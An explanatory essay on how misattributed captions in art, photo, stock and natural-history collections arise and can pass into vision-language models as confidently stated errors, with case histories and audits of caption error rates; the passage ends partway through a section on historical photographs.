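# How misattributed captions in image archives become confident errors in multimodal models

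## What a caption is, and how models learn from it

Walter Shaw Sparrow's *Women Painters of the World* (1905) printed a photograph of a self-portrait by Michaelina Wautier of Brussels, from Earl Spencer's collection, but named the painter as Artemisia Gentileschi, the Italian artist who worked for Charles I. The error lasted about eighty years, according to The Spectator's *How sure are we that all the Michaelina Wautiers at the RA* (2026). In 2012 Project Gutenberg, a free online library, put Sparrow's book on the web with the caption unchanged.

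Museums, archives and stock libraries publish very large numbers of pictures, and some of the captions give the wrong artist, sitter, species, place or date. These mistakes now spread beyond the original page because developers use captions to train vision-language models. A vision-language model takes in pictures and text together and produces a description, an answer to a question, or a score for how well a text fits a picture. It learns from image-text pairs, each made up of one picture and one caption. Developers take millions or billions of these pairs from the web, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models. If Gentileschi's name appears in enough captions for the Spencer portrait, a model could fluently give that name, without hedging, when asked who painted it.

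### Captions, catalogue records and alt text

A caption is any text published with a picture that says what the picture shows or who made it. Captions include the title under a reproduction, the maker's name in a museum database and the hidden text in a web page's code. Different people write each of these.

Sparrow wrote his captions as the editor of a book. In his caption for the Spencer picture, he named the wrong painter, described the portrait as "executed by herself", and assigned it to the seventeenth-century Bolognese School. He added that the painter lived from 1590 to 1642 and spent some time in England. Because the picture is a self-portrait, he also misidentified the sitter, and the school, dates and biography were wrong too.

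A museum's caption is usually based on a catalogue record, a structured entry for an object with separate fields for maker, date, place and title. Cataloguers write these records, often following published rules. *Categories for the Description of Works of Art*, a set of guidelines from the Getty, an art institution in Los Angeles, has around 540 categories and subcategories. A small core of these is the minimum for identifying a work, and it includes the maker and the date of creation. Getty's *Definitions of Categories* allows for uncertainty and nuance in both fields, so a cataloguer can qualify a name or a year.

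The entry in the maker field is an attribution, which the Fitzwilliam Museum's glossary entry *Attribution* defines as the ascription of an object to a creator, place or date. Getty lists the evidence a cataloguer can use: a signature or inscription, an expert's analysis of the style, or documents such as inventories, letters and bills of sale. Signatures can mislead, as on a scroll of a parakeet in Boston's Museum of Fine Arts that bears the signature of the emperor Hui Zong but that specialists attribute to an anonymous court academician. Cataloguing rules don't allow the field to be left empty, so when no name is available, the cataloguer enters something like "unknown Florentine".

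For doubtful attributions, the same rules provide qualifiers graded by certainty. "Possibly by" means significant uncertainty, "attributed to" means minor to moderate uncertainty, and "probably by" means slightly more confidence than "attributed to". "Formerly attributed to" records a name that scholars once accepted but have since dropped. A name with no qualifier means that the museum and most or all scholars consider the attribution certain. Anyone who copies a record without its qualifier therefore presents a doubtful attribution as certain.

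Alt text is the text in a web page's code that stands in for an image. W3C, a web standards consortium, describes it as equivalent content for people who cannot process images or have turned off image loading. Blind readers hear it through screen-reading software. The page's author writes it, and the rules for HTML, the code of web pages, would keep most names out if followed. Under WHATWG's *Living Standard*, the current HTML specification, alt text should never contain anything that could count as the image's caption, title or legend. In one of the standard's examples, a news photograph of a president, the alt text describes her forehead, cheerful look and dark hair, and the visible caption gives her office and the photographer's credit.

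Getty's own website follows this division in Youkhana's (2026) article *Why Were These Two Women Nearly Written Out of Art History?* The description that appears to serve as alt text for Wautier's self-portrait mentions a woman sitting in a chair with an artist's palette. It names nobody, so it would have been just as true in 1905. The caption next to it names Wautier.

In practice, people follow the HTML rule loosely. *MCM-DPO* (2025), a paper on generating alt text automatically, draws its data from Twitter and Pinterest and reports that the alt text users write is often flawed and follows no consistent standard. Alt text is the usual source of training captions, so these flaws matter for models as well as for accessibility. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes the captions in large web collections, including alt text, as typically "short, formulaic, and noisy". If every page author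 followed the HTML rule, a model trained on alt text would learn little about who painted what. Names, correct or not, end up in alt text when page authors paste in a title or credit line.

### Mismatch and misattribution

A mismatched caption does not describe the picture at all, such as "truck" on a photograph of a cat, and anyone who looks at both will notice. A misattributed caption is plausible but names the wrong person, species or place. For example, "Artemisia Gentileschi, self-portrait" fits the general appearance of Wautier's self-portrait, which shows a woman painter at her easel in seventeenth-century dress, but it names the wrong painter. Other examples are a moth labelled as a closely related species and a street scene labelled with the wrong town.

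A misattribution is harder to notice because the picture does not contradict it. Anyone who knows what trucks look like can see that "truck" is wrong, but recognizing that "Gentileschi" is wrong requires knowing something about Gentileschi and Wautier that the photograph may not contain.

Specialists looking at the actual canvas have had the same difficulty. da Silva (2026), in *Michaelina Wautier’s work was lost, hidden or misattributed to men*, lists the names that experts gave to her largest painting, *The Triumph of Bacchus*: the School of Rubens, a copyist after Rubens, Luca Giordano, and Cornelis Schut. Gustav Glück, a curator at the Vienna museum that owns it, thought the conception too vigorous and coarse for a woman. At least once, scholars attributed a work of hers to a man although her name was on it. Part of the evidence for her authorship came from an inventory, which an image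 file on the web doesn't include. The keeper of an archduke's collection had recorded the *Bacchus* as by "N. Woutiers", as The Spectator recounts, but confusion about who painted it still lasted for about three centuries.

Even the correct caption can be uncertain. Indiana University's *Michaelina Wautier* calls the Gentileschi attribution mistaken and dates the self-portrait to 1649, while MFA Boston's *Michaelina Wautier and ‘The Five Senses’* dates it to about 1645 and Youkhana to about 1650. The Spectator's critic also asked why the bacchante in the *Triumph*, whom curators call "undoubtedly" Wautier's likeness of herself, is younger and blonde and has eyes of a different colour. The curator answered that Wautier had disguised herself out of modesty. In the arts, a false attribution usually means one that experts now reject, and they will presumably come to reject some of the names they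 accept today.

Much of the work on bad captions concerns errors that a viewer can see. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) used a model to write deliberately false captions for testing how well other models match pictures with text. Each caption had to change an important visual detail, such as an object, a number or a colour, so that "a careful viewer can see it is wrong". This is a harder test than the cat and the truck, but a model can still pass it by comparing the caption with the picture. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), which documents an image-generating model, describes filtering the training data to remove "severely mismatched or uninformative captions", a description that does not fit Sparrow's caption.

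### Matching pictures to captions, and writing captions from pictures

Developers train models on image-text pairs in two main ways. One is contrastive training, in which the model learns to match pictures with captions. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length, so the program can compute how similar the two are. The program compares every picture in a batch with every caption in that batch, then adjusts both encoders so that each picture's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. After many batches, the model can score how well any text fits any picture, including pictures that were not in its training data.

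The method assumes that a picture and a text from the same sample are a positive pair, and that a picture and a text from different samples are a negative one. *Bridging Visual Affective Gap* (2025), a paper about emotion in images, states this assumption for pairs that match well. The method does not check whether a caption is true. If the Spencer portrait is in a batch with pictures of a cat, a harbour and a truck, "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" is the right answer by definition, and it also describes the portrait better than the other captions do. If a second copy of the portrait appeared in the same batch under Wautier's name, the basic method would treat her name as a negative for the first copy and push the two apart. Researchers know that the assumption can fail, and for pairs that match only in part, *Bridging Visual Affective Gap* adds a search for other images with a strong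 factual link to the text, so that training does not wrongly count them as negatives.

In generative training, the image encoder passes its numbers to a language model, which learns to predict the caption one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Vo explains that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. In a vision-language model, that probability also depends on the picture. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the caption. For the Spencer portrait, a caption like Sparrow's follows "Self-portrait by" with "Artemisia", so training makes "Artemisia" more probable after that picture and those words. When the trained model answers a question, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

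The two methods produce different kinds of error. A purely contrastive model can only rank the names it is given, so it cannot pick Wautier if she is missing from the list. A generative model produces a name without needing a list.

Developers often combine the methods by feeding the output of a contrastively trained image encoder into a large language model. The language model has usually learned a great deal from text before it receives any images, so it can also learn a false name from text alone. For example, the text of the Project Gutenberg edition of Sparrow's book links Gentileschi to a self-portrait in Earl Spencer's collection, and a language model can learn that link without the photograph. A wrong answer about the portrait could therefore come from an image-text pair, from text, or from both, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

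### What an assistant adds

To make a chat assistant that accepts pictures, developers train the model further on examples of requests and suitable replies. This instruction training teaches it to respond to "Who painted this?" with an answer instead of another caption. Vo describes the result as a general-purpose assistant that follows ordinary-language commands about images. Instruction training affects the form and tone of the answer, but there is no obvious reason for it to correct a name the model learned earlier, unless the examples happen to include that picture.

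Many assistants can also search the web while they answer and add the text they find to the model's input. This could well help with the Spencer portrait, since a search might turn up MFA Boston's caption with Wautier's name, but it might also turn up Sparrow. An inherited error is a false answer that repeats a false caption in the model's training data, so a false name that the assistant has just read on a web page doesn't count. The two are hard to tell apart in a test that leaves search on.

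### Confidence and calibration

A model can express confidence in an answer explicitly, as a probability or percentage, or implicitly through wording, as when "by Gentileschi" implies more confidence than "possibly by Gentileschi". Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. If a model names the painters of 100 pictures with 90 per cent confidence in each name, it is well calibrated if about 90 names are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so one wrong name at 90 per cent is little evidence of overconfidence, since about one in ten such names should be wrong. If testers take the correct answers from the same captions the model learned from, they will count a mistaken "Gentileschi" as correct, and the model will look well calibrated on the pictures where the captions misled it.

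A wrong name passes from an archive to a user in five steps: someone records it, websites copy it, developers collect the copy and its picture into a training set, a model trains on the pair, and the model repeats the name to a user, perhaps with no sign of doubt. Filtering and rewriting change the training set, while source labels and corrected records can help earlier, where the caption originates, or later, when an assistant looks something up.

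## How captions become wrong in museums, archives and stock libraries

The 1905 photograph of Wautier's self-portrait shows the name "Artemisia" on the base of a column at the left of the picture. The name is no longer on the canvas, and nobody knows who put it there or why. Sparrow may well have read the painter's name off the painting. If so, the mistake is older than his book and began with whoever added the name, perhaps an owner or a dealer.

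A genuine signature does not always prevent misattribution. Smithsonian magazine reports that around half of Wautier's 35 surviving works bear her signature, yet people often credited her paintings to men, including her brother Charles.

### Old labels that nobody checks

In March 1945 Laura Agassiz gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences three family portraits, of her late husband Maximilian, his father Alexander and his grandfather Louis, the naturalist. *An Archival Mystery* (Lavoie, 2026) recounts that the Academy identified one of the sitters as Louis, although the description in its record did not match the painting and the man did not look like the photographs of Louis. Several decades later, somebody changed the name in the record to John Quincy Adams, whom the sitter does not resemble either, and an appraiser repeated that name in 2001. A later guess was Maximilian, but he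 was born in 1866, and the style and clothes point to the mid-nineteenth century. The archivists have now removed Louis Agassiz and Adams from the record and do not know who the man is.

Anyone could have caught the first error by comparing the record, the painting and a photograph, but a record with a name in it looks complete, so people had little reason to check.

A portrait misattributed to the mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre originally had a correct but incomplete caption. *Legendre who?* (2009), a blog post on research by Peter Duren, traces the error to an early nineteenth-century book of portraits. The publisher printed only the surname under the portrait of Louis Legendre, a revolutionary politician, though the index gave his full name. The book also had portraits of the mathematicians Lagrange, Monge, Carnot and Condorcet, so a reader could easily assume that this Legendre was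 the mathematician. The first known use of the picture for Adrien-Marie dates from 1900, 67 years after his death, when nobody alive remembered his face. Gérard Michon, apparently the first mathematician to find out, learned of the error in 2007. The portrait appeared in many books on the history of mathematics, including the blogger's own.

Some copies have been corrected. MacTutor's *Adrien-Marie Legendre*, a biography page at the University of St Andrews, now shows a caricature by Julien-Léopold Boilly, the only known portrait of the mathematician. But The Morgan Library & Museum's *Legendre*, a catalogue record for a lithograph, reads "Louis Legendre, French mathematician", which combines the politician's first name with the mathematician's profession.

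Historians have also revised the location attributed to a photograph commonly known as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa". It shows a German soldier about to shoot a kneeling man at the edge of a mass grave. Al Moss, a Holocaust survivor, gave it to the news agency UPI, which circulated it in 1961 during the trial of Adolf Eichmann. Someone had apparently written the title on the back of the photograph, according to PetaPixel's *Historian Finally Identifies Nazi in Infamous Holocaust Photo Using AI* (2025).

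DW's *Holocaust photo* (2025) describes how the correction came from a sharper print, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum received with the war diaries of Walter Materna, an Austrian soldier. A note on its back placed the killing in the citadel of Berdychiv, about 55 miles from Vinnytsia, on 28 July 1941. Materna's diary entry for that day describes the murder of hundreds of Jews at the same pit. The historian Jürgen Matthäus published the finding in a 2023 research note, *The last Jew in Vinnitsa*. Like the old location, the new one depends on handwriting on the back of a print, but the diary and a comparison of old and recent images of the site also support it.

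Kenyon College's *Photograph Known as The Last Jew in Vinnitsa*, an archive record for one of the 1961 press prints, contains all the competing places. Vinnitsa is in the title. UPI's caption, which the archivist transcribed, has "somewhere in Poland", and Poland is also a keyword. A collector's note further down gives Matthäus's view that the place was Berdichev, an older spelling of Berdychiv. A program that copies only the title and keywords will collect two wrong places and miss the right one, which is in the note.

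### Attributions that change while the copies stay the same

In August 2025 a Dutch journalist recognized a portrait of a lady in an Argentine property advertisement. Nazis had looted the painting from Jacques Goudstikker, a Jewish art dealer in Amsterdam. Many news reports named Giuseppe Ghislandi, also called Fra Galgario, as the painter, and *Argentina officials recover missing painting stolen by Nazis* (Sigal and Bustamante, 2025) did so without a qualifier.

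That name came from Goudstikker's inventory documents, according to ArtDependence's *Looted Nazi Painting in Argentina is by Giacomo Ceruti* (2026). Two specialists working for the Argentine courts, Ángel Miguel Navarro and Alejo Gabriel Lo Russo, rejected it and attributed the painting to Ceruti, another northern Italian of the period. They chose him because the painter had not idealized the sitter and because the careful treatment of the clothes reminded them of Ceruti's portrait of a marchioness.

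The art historian Roberto Longhi had proposed Ceruti as the painter in 1927, and Mina Gregori agreed in 1984. People who trace stolen art had a good reason to keep using Ghislandi, the name in the inventory, because a claim depends on matching the object to the owner's papers. Reporters had no such reason and presumably used the name they found first, and their 2025 stories still name Ghislandi. The case for Ceruti is largely about style, and the court's specialists noted that opinion had shifted between the two painters over the years, so the attribution could change again.

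Gentileschi's own work has also been misattributed. Her *Susanna and the Elders* spent more than a century in store at Hampton Court Palace under the label "French School", according to the Royal Collection Trust. Smithsonian magazine reports that it had been misattributed for at least two centuries, first to a male artist. Overpainting and discoloured varnish hid the evidence of style. Curators matched the picture to a description in an inventory of Charles I's collection, and conservation treatment revealed the king's brand on the back of the canvas, but a photograph of the front would have included neither the inventory description nor the brand.

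### How qualifiers disappear

"French School" belongs to a second group of qualifiers. Unlike "attributed to" or "probably by", these describe work by somebody other than the named artist:

| Qualifier | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Workshop of, studio of | Assistants made it on the artist's premises, perhaps under supervision |
| Circle of | An unidentified artist of the same period, close to the named one |
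| Follower of | Someone working in the artist's style, not necessarily a pupil |
| Manner of | An imitation of the style, usually from a later date |
| After | A copy of one of the artist's works, of any date |
| School of | A loose link to an artist's style, or to a city or country |

Museums and auction houses differ on the finer points of qualifiers such as "attributed to" and "after", but the difference between the two matters when someone drops the qualifier from a caption. A caption shortened from "attributed to Rubens" to "Rubens" may still be right, but one shortened from "after Rubens" names a painter whom the cataloguer had ruled out.

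The former labels that da Silva lists for Wautier's *Triumph of Bacchus*, for example, include "School of Rubens" and a copy after Rubens. Shortening either label to a name and a title gives "Rubens, *The Triumph of Bacchus*", which is a stronger attribution than either label. Dropping "formerly attributed to" is worse, because it leaves only the rejected name.

Captions can become wrong without anyone being careless. A museum database often keeps the artist's name in one field, so that visitors can search for it, and a qualifier such as "attributed to" in another field or a free-text note. An export with columns for only title, artist and date then includes the name but omits the qualifier. Van Hooland, Bontemps and Kaufman (2008), in *Answering the Call for more Accountability*, point out that some museum data still suffered from the character limits of 1970s punch cards. Page headings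 and file names are short too, and the qualifier is easy to cut because the line still makes sense without it.

### Wrong pictures and wrong fields

Sometimes an accurate caption is attached to the wrong picture. iMediaEthics' *This Monkey is not Mitt Romney, Getty Removes Photo Error* describes a photograph of a monkey in a red shirt that carried a caption about Romney speaking at a campaign rally in Iowa. The caption presumably belonged to another photograph. The picture was held by Getty Images, a commercial agency separate from the Getty in Los Angeles.

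A photograph can be misattributed when it shows someone similar to the person named. The artist Mark Hess used an old photograph to paint the Black rodeo star Bill Pickett for *Legends of the West*, a 1994 sheet of US stamps. An inscription on the photograph and several reference works identified the man as Bill, but the family said he was Bill's brother Ben.

Ruth Murphey, a dealer in Pickett memorabilia, noticed the picture in 1993 in a draft chapter of an album about the stamps. She told PhotoAssist, the contractor assembling the material, but the Postal Service replied that it was too late to change the stamp. A newspaper reported the story in January 1994, a relative went to Washington to look at the sheet, and the Postal Service recalled the sheet after printing more than five million copies. According to Bigalke's *Behind-the-scenes look at the Legends of the West fiasco*, four post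 offices had already sold 183 sheets by then.

The identification of the man as Ben is less certain than most retellings suggest. The stamp yearbook that Bigalke quotes describes him as a man "whom relatives say" was Ben. Hess writes on the Hess Design Works website that, to his knowledge, nobody ever absolutely confirmed it. The Postal Service did not need to settle the matter, because it could have Bill repainted from an undisputed photograph, but an archive that holds the original photograph has to decide what to put in the sitter field.

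A wrong entry in a name field can also cause errors even when the visible caption is correct. The sports broadcaster ESPN once posted a photograph of the rapper 2 Chainz and tagged it as Future, another rapper. Awful Announcing, a sports media site, found the tag "People: Future" on the photographs in Getty Images' data. The site could not tell whether Getty or NBA Entertainment, which had supplied the pictures, had made the mistake.

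Van Hooland and colleagues ran error-checking software on 69,719 records from the ethnographic department of the Royal Museum for Central Africa in Belgium. The date of collecting appeared in 52 different formats, which they attribute to staff sometimes entering other information in that field. Another check found 39 records that listed the number of objects as zero. They also report that trained specialists used to describe collections, but museums now tend to give data entry to administrative staff, apprentices or students. Software can flag a count of zero as impossible, but it has no such rule for a plausible wrong name. Van Hooland and colleagues leave judgements of accuracy to people.

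### Stock libraries and the photographer's guess

Stock libraries mostly rely on contributing photographers to write the titles, captions and keywords. Alex Wild, who writes about and photographs insects, explains that publishers, photo editors and agencies trust photographers to know what they photographed (quoted in Improbable Research's *Bugged by buggy bug IDs*, 2011). This works for familiar subjects like the Eiffel Tower, but photographers often don't know enough to identify technical subjects, and the people who select pictures lack the training to catch the mistakes. Wild's example is a book about bees with a fly on the cover. In the original column, Scientific American's *Why are media insects misidentified?*, he suggests that taxonomists contribute more pictures to stock libraries.

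Stock agencies have moderators, but they mostly cannot check species names. Mills (2023), in *Incorrectly labelled images*, complained on Adobe's user forum that many Adobe Stock pictures tagged "Diaspididae", the armoured scale insects, show soft scales, a different family. The reply marked as the correct answer said that nobody could expect Adobe's moderators to know. In *Where to report incorrect title/description on stock image?* (2025), another customer had found an alder or a related tree labelled as an oak, but the menu for reporting a picture had no option for a wrong title. These complaints come from users, who see only the errors that moderators missed, but they suggest that a buyer who recognises a wrong caption has no easy way to get it fixed.

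Wrong captions can have more serious consequences than a wrong insect on a book cover. Whitehead (2013) reported on a forum for contributors to Alamy, another agency, that the Telegraph had used two wrongly captioned photographs of fungi from Alamy's library. She warned photographers not to identify mushrooms by looking for a similar picture on the internet. Another contributor recommended a similar method for plants, which was to search for the suspected name and reconsider if the results looked very different. This would catch the error with the alder, but it would not distinguish two similar species. If the pictures in the results have the wrong name, the photographer will copy it onto a new one.

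Stock contributors also have an incentive to add inaccurate keywords, because keywords determine which searches a picture appears in. According to an annoyed colleague, one Alamy contributor had tagged every safari photograph with several species and several locations.

A correct caption still helps only if the buyer reads it. In 2008 Terry McCaffrey of the US Postal Service searched several picture libraries for a new image of the Statue of Liberty. He chose a close-up of the face by Raimund Linke from Getty Images, but it showed the replica outside a Las Vegas casino. *Davidson v. United States* (Bruggink, 2018), the judgment in the sculptor's copyright case, describes in detail how this happened. McCaffrey chose the picture alone in an afternoon. The real statue had already been on more than 20 stamps, and he wanted something "different and unique". The sculptor had deliberately given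 the replica a softer, more modern face, so the photograph may have appealed to McCaffrey because it showed the replica, which he mistook for the original. PhotoAssist, the contractor from the Pickett case, failed to identify the subject.

Accounts conflict over the caption of the photo of the Las Vegas replica that the US Postal Service used on its Statue of Liberty stamp. In the Los Angeles Times' *The wrong Lady Liberty winds up on postage stamp* (2011), a Postal Service spokesman blamed the label, saying that it named only the Statue of Liberty. Good Morning America likewise reported that the description did not mention a replica. But PetaPixel's *US Postal Service Uses Photo of Wrong Statue of Liberty on Stamp* (2011) links to a Getty Images page that identified the statue as the Las Vegas replica. Both versions could be true if someone edited the page after the news came out.

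An employee of Sunipix, a stock photography company, told the Postal Service in March 2011 that its Statue of Liberty stamp showed the Las Vegas replica. The Postal Service had printed 10.5 billion of the stamps by June. Newsday's *USPS used Vegas replica for Lady Liberty stamp* reports that the agency changed its press materials to mention the replica. The agency kept selling the stamp until 2014.

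### Credit lines that name the wrong party

A credit line often names whoever owns, publishes or distributes a picture, and readers can mistake that for the person who made it. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz searched for the word "copyright" in a 40-million-image part of LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. One result was the cover photograph of Peter Frampton's 1976 live album *Frampton Comes Alive!*, with the copyright credited to Ticketmaster. Schultz supposes that this was either a mistake or a claim to the whole web page, where the company was selling tickets for an anniversary tour. If the notice referred to the page, it became a false statement about the photograph when someone paired the two.

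Schultz then names the photographer as Richard E. Allen. San Francisco Art Exchange, a gallery that sells the photographer's prints, gives his name as Richard E. Aaron on its page *Peter Frampton, Frampton Comes Alive! Album Cover, 1975*.

Museum records can have the same ambiguity without anyone making a mistake. The National Postal Museum's record for the *29c Bill Pickett stamp* lists the United States Postal Service as "Creator". This is reasonable because the Postal Service issued the stamp, but it will mislead anyone looking for the name of the painter, Hess.

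Some false credits are deliberate. Hyperallergic's *The Unsettling Story of a Creative Commons Photo Scam* describes emails from someone calling himself Aldwin Sturdivant, who asked website owners to credit his site for photographs they had used. One owner, Eric San Juan, was sure he had correctly credited a photographer named Cassidy. But when he went back to the picture's page on Wikimedia Commons, a free image library, the caption now named Sturdivant, and San Juan acknowledged an error he had not made.

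## How many captions are wrong

Wautier's self-portrait and the Las Vegas statue are known errors because somebody noticed them. Estimating how common caption errors are requires checking the correct captions too. Researchers who have done this counted quite different things as "wrong", and their results range from about 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

### How to measure a rate

Suppose an archive has 100,000 captioned photographs. An auditor draws 300 records at random and checks each caption against evidence other than the caption. If 12 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 12/300, or 4 per cent. Another random sample of 300 might have included 8 wrong captions, or 17, so the auditor should also give a range.

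One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson score interval. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of wrong captions in the sample (0.04), n is the sample size (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The centre comes to 0.0458 and the distance to either limit is 0.0228, so the interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.9 per cent. In this archive that means somewhere between 2,300 and 6,900 wrong captions. The "95 per cent" describes the method: if many auditors each drew 300 records and calculated an interval this way, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

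The size of the archive hardly affects the precision of the estimate, as long as the archive is much larger than the sample. A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If 48 of 1,200 captions are wrong, the rate is 4 per cent, the same as for 12 of 300, and the interval is 3.0 to 5.3 per cent. This is about half as wide as the interval for 300 captions, but requires checking four times as many.

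The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for captions that the auditor cannot show to be right or wrong, such as a name on a portrait like the American Academy's, whose sitter the archivists still cannot identify. If 30 of the 300 captions were like that, in addition to the 12 wrong ones, the share of wrong captions in the sample could be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent.

A sample that is not random can give a misleading error rate. Suppose that 4,000 of an archive's 100,000 captions are wrong, and that visitors report 100 captions, 80 of which are wrong. Dividing 80 by the 100 reports gives 80 per cent, and dividing it by the whole archive gives 0.08 per cent. The true rate is 4 per cent, but nobody could work that out from the reports without knowing how many captions the visitors had looked at and how many errors they could recognize.

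### Plant specimens and the meaning of "wrong"

The highest error rate for a scientific collection comes from herbaria, which keep dried plants labelled with their species, place and collector. *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (Goodwin, Harris and colleagues, 2015) traced every name that botanists had given to about 4,500 specimens of *Aframomum*, a genus of African gingers, in 40 herbaria in 21 countries. It compared these names with those in a new monograph revising the whole genus. At least 58 per cent of the specimens had the wrong name before the revision.

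The study counted a specimen's name as wrong if it belonged to another species, was an outdated synonym for the right species, or gave only the genus or family. J. Louis collected one such plant in 1938 and identified only its family. In 1945 W. Mullenders named it *Aframomum alboviolaceum*. J.M. Lock decided in 1976 that it fitted no known species and relabelled it "*Aframomum* sp.", which means an unidentified member of the genus. In 2014 D.J. Harris and A. Wortley named it as a new species, *Aframomum lutarium*, in their monograph. All three earlier labels count as wrong under the study's definition, although only Mullenders's named the wrong species and Lock's was accurate but imprecise.

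Harris co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the revision, so the 58 per cent measures disagreement with work that is partly his own. This is hard to avoid, because only the people who have just revised the gingers are able to check 4,500 of them.

News coverage extended the finding well beyond gingers. Mongabay ran the headline *50% of world's natural history specimens may have wrong names* (2015), and the University of Oxford's own news page had a similar one. A botanist who had revised two tropical plant genera raised three objections in the Phylobotanist blog post *Do half the natural history specimens in the world really have the wrong name?* (2015). The botanist disclosed knowing one of the study's authors.

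One complaint was about the choice of genus. Botanists write a monograph when a genus has gone without one for decades, so they should expect many errors, and the blog argues that such a genus is a poor guide to the others. Another was that the headline extended a result about tropical plants to all specimens, including those collected near the herbarium in places like Britain or Japan, where botanists know the local flora well. The last was about calling synonyms "wrong", since anyone who uses a synonym has still identified the right plant.

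The last complaint about the headline figure is fair. In the main text, Goodwin and colleagues give a single percentage for all the kinds of wrong name, though a chart in the paper shows synonyms and labels with only a genus or family separately. The share of gingers that had another species' name was lower than that percentage.

Goodwin and colleagues have a better case for their choice of genus. They argue that most tropical plant groups have had no monograph in the last 50 years, which would make a neglected genus typical of the tropics. They also looked at the dipterocarps, a family of commercially important trees that a botanist had revised fairly recently. Collectors often split one plant into duplicates for several herbaria, so the duplicates should all have the same name. Among 9,222 such collections, 29.1 per cent had different names in different herbaria.

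That measures disagreement, so it misses errors when herbaria share the same wrong name. But if every collection with conflicting names includes at least one specimen without the current name, at least 2,684 of the 21,075 specimens, or about 13 per cent, were wrong in the study's broad sense.

The paper's third dataset came from GBIF, an online database that combines records from many collections. Of 560 names in use for morning glories (*Ipomoea*), 40 per cent were synonyms and 16 per cent were invalid, erroneous or unrecognized. These percentages count each name once, whether it appears on one specimen or a thousand, so they are a poor guide to how many specimens have a bad label.

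Goodwin and colleagues concluded only that more than half of tropical specimens were probably misnamed. They added that the same could be true of temperate plants and that insects might be worse, but they had no data on either. Phylobotanist guesses "5% perhaps" for the botanist's own herbarium. If that rate is right for well-studied groups, and neglected groups with a rate of 58 per cent make up a tenth of some herbarium, the overall rate would be about 10 per cent. Extrapolating from the neglected groups would overestimate it by a factor of nearly six.

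### Birds in a small museum

In *A critical evaluation of the exotic bird collection of the Šariš Museum*, Mikula, Csanády and Hromada (2018) checked all 465 of the Slovak museum's birds from species that do not occur in Slovakia, and counted wrong, missing and outdated names separately. Because they checked the whole collection, their counts have no sampling error, at least as a description of that collection.

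Most of the birds were on display, so the researchers photographed them with their data cards and identified them from the photographs, using an online handbook. They asked experts and members of birdwatching forums about doubtful cases. Ninety-five birds (20.4 per cent) had a wrong species name or none, and another 79 (17 per cent) had names that were once correct but needed updating.

Only 22 of the 95 birds had a wrong name, which is 4.7 per cent of the collection. The other 73 had no species name, so nobody could learn a false one from them. Among the 392 birds that had a species name, about 5.6 per cent had the wrong one.

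One of the 22 was a Cuban black hawk, a species found only in Cuba and rare in collections, which had been labelled as a different hawk. Mikula and colleagues blame the errors and gaps partly on Eastern Bloc scientists' limited access to bird handbooks. They expect such problems to build up in old collections that nobody has re-examined, in local museums with a few foreign specimens, and in collections run by amateurs or by experts with uneven knowledge. The Šariš Museum's exotic birds fit that description fairly well, so 5.6 per cent may be higher than the rate for museum birds in general.

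The 79 outdated names are mostly harmless, because a reader can look up the old name and find the new one. For ten of them, though, taxonomists had split one species into two or more, so the old name may now refer to a different bird. An outdated attribution for a painting is also worse than an ordinary synonym, because it names a different painter, as when a work by Ceruti is still captioned "Ghislandi".

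### Animal pictures from a web search

The largest expert check of picture labels in this group concerns ImageNet-1k, a set of pictures in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals. The specialists examined the 13,450 pictures of wild animals (269 classes of 50 pictures each) in the validation set, the part used for testing, and judged whether each label matched the animal. The majority decided, and a tie counted as a match.

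They judged 12.3 per cent of the labels wrong. Birds had the lowest error rate, at 7 per cent, and reptiles the highest, at 27 per cent. In 16 classes, at least half the pictures were wrong. The black-footed ferret, an endangered and nocturnal American species, had the most errors, with 48 of its 50 pictures wrong. Nearly all of those showed pet ferrets indoors. The "goldfinch" class has the scientific name of the European species, but 90 per cent of its pictures were wrong, and most of those showed the American goldfinch.

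These labels came from a list of class names that ImageNet's makers started with, rather than from a museum or an archive. The makers collected pictures for each name through Google Image Search and asked members of the public to confirm them. A wrong label could therefore come from the photographer's text, the search engine or the person who confirmed the picture.

The 12.3 per cent figure is a good measure of errors in ImageNet's animal labels but a poor guide to how many photographers' captions were wrong, because a correct caption can lead to a wrong label. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox, and 92 per cent of the pictures in the kit fox class were wrong because they showed the young of other species. A photographer who captioned such a picture "fox kit" had made no mistake. The error appeared when someone took the words for a species name. Similarly,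 many of the "leaf beetles" were other beetles sitting on leaves.

The figure is also an average over classes of equal size, so a rare ferret counts as much as a common bird. Classes that named a single species had an error rate of 15.5 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for broader ones such as "scorpion". This is consistent with people making more mistakes with more specific labels, and captions in collections are often more specific still.

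### Historical photographs

One large review of historical photographs followed a political dispute over an exhibition about the crimes of the Wehrmacht, Germany's armed forces in the Second World War. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research took the exhibition on tour from 1995 to 1999. Critics claimed that some of its 1,433 photographs were fakes or showed the victims of Soviet forces. The institute closed the exhibition and appointed a commission of historians to examine it. According to RFE/RL (2000), the commission consisted of seven Germans and an American.

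The commission found no forgeries. According to the House of Austrian History's page *1995*, it found fewer than 20 photographs with incorrect labels, or less than 1.4 per cent. In *„Und an den Fotos entzündete sich die Kritik“*, the photography historian Arani (2002) reports that about a dozen of these showed crimes by Hungarian and Finnish soldiers, and two showed victims of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police.

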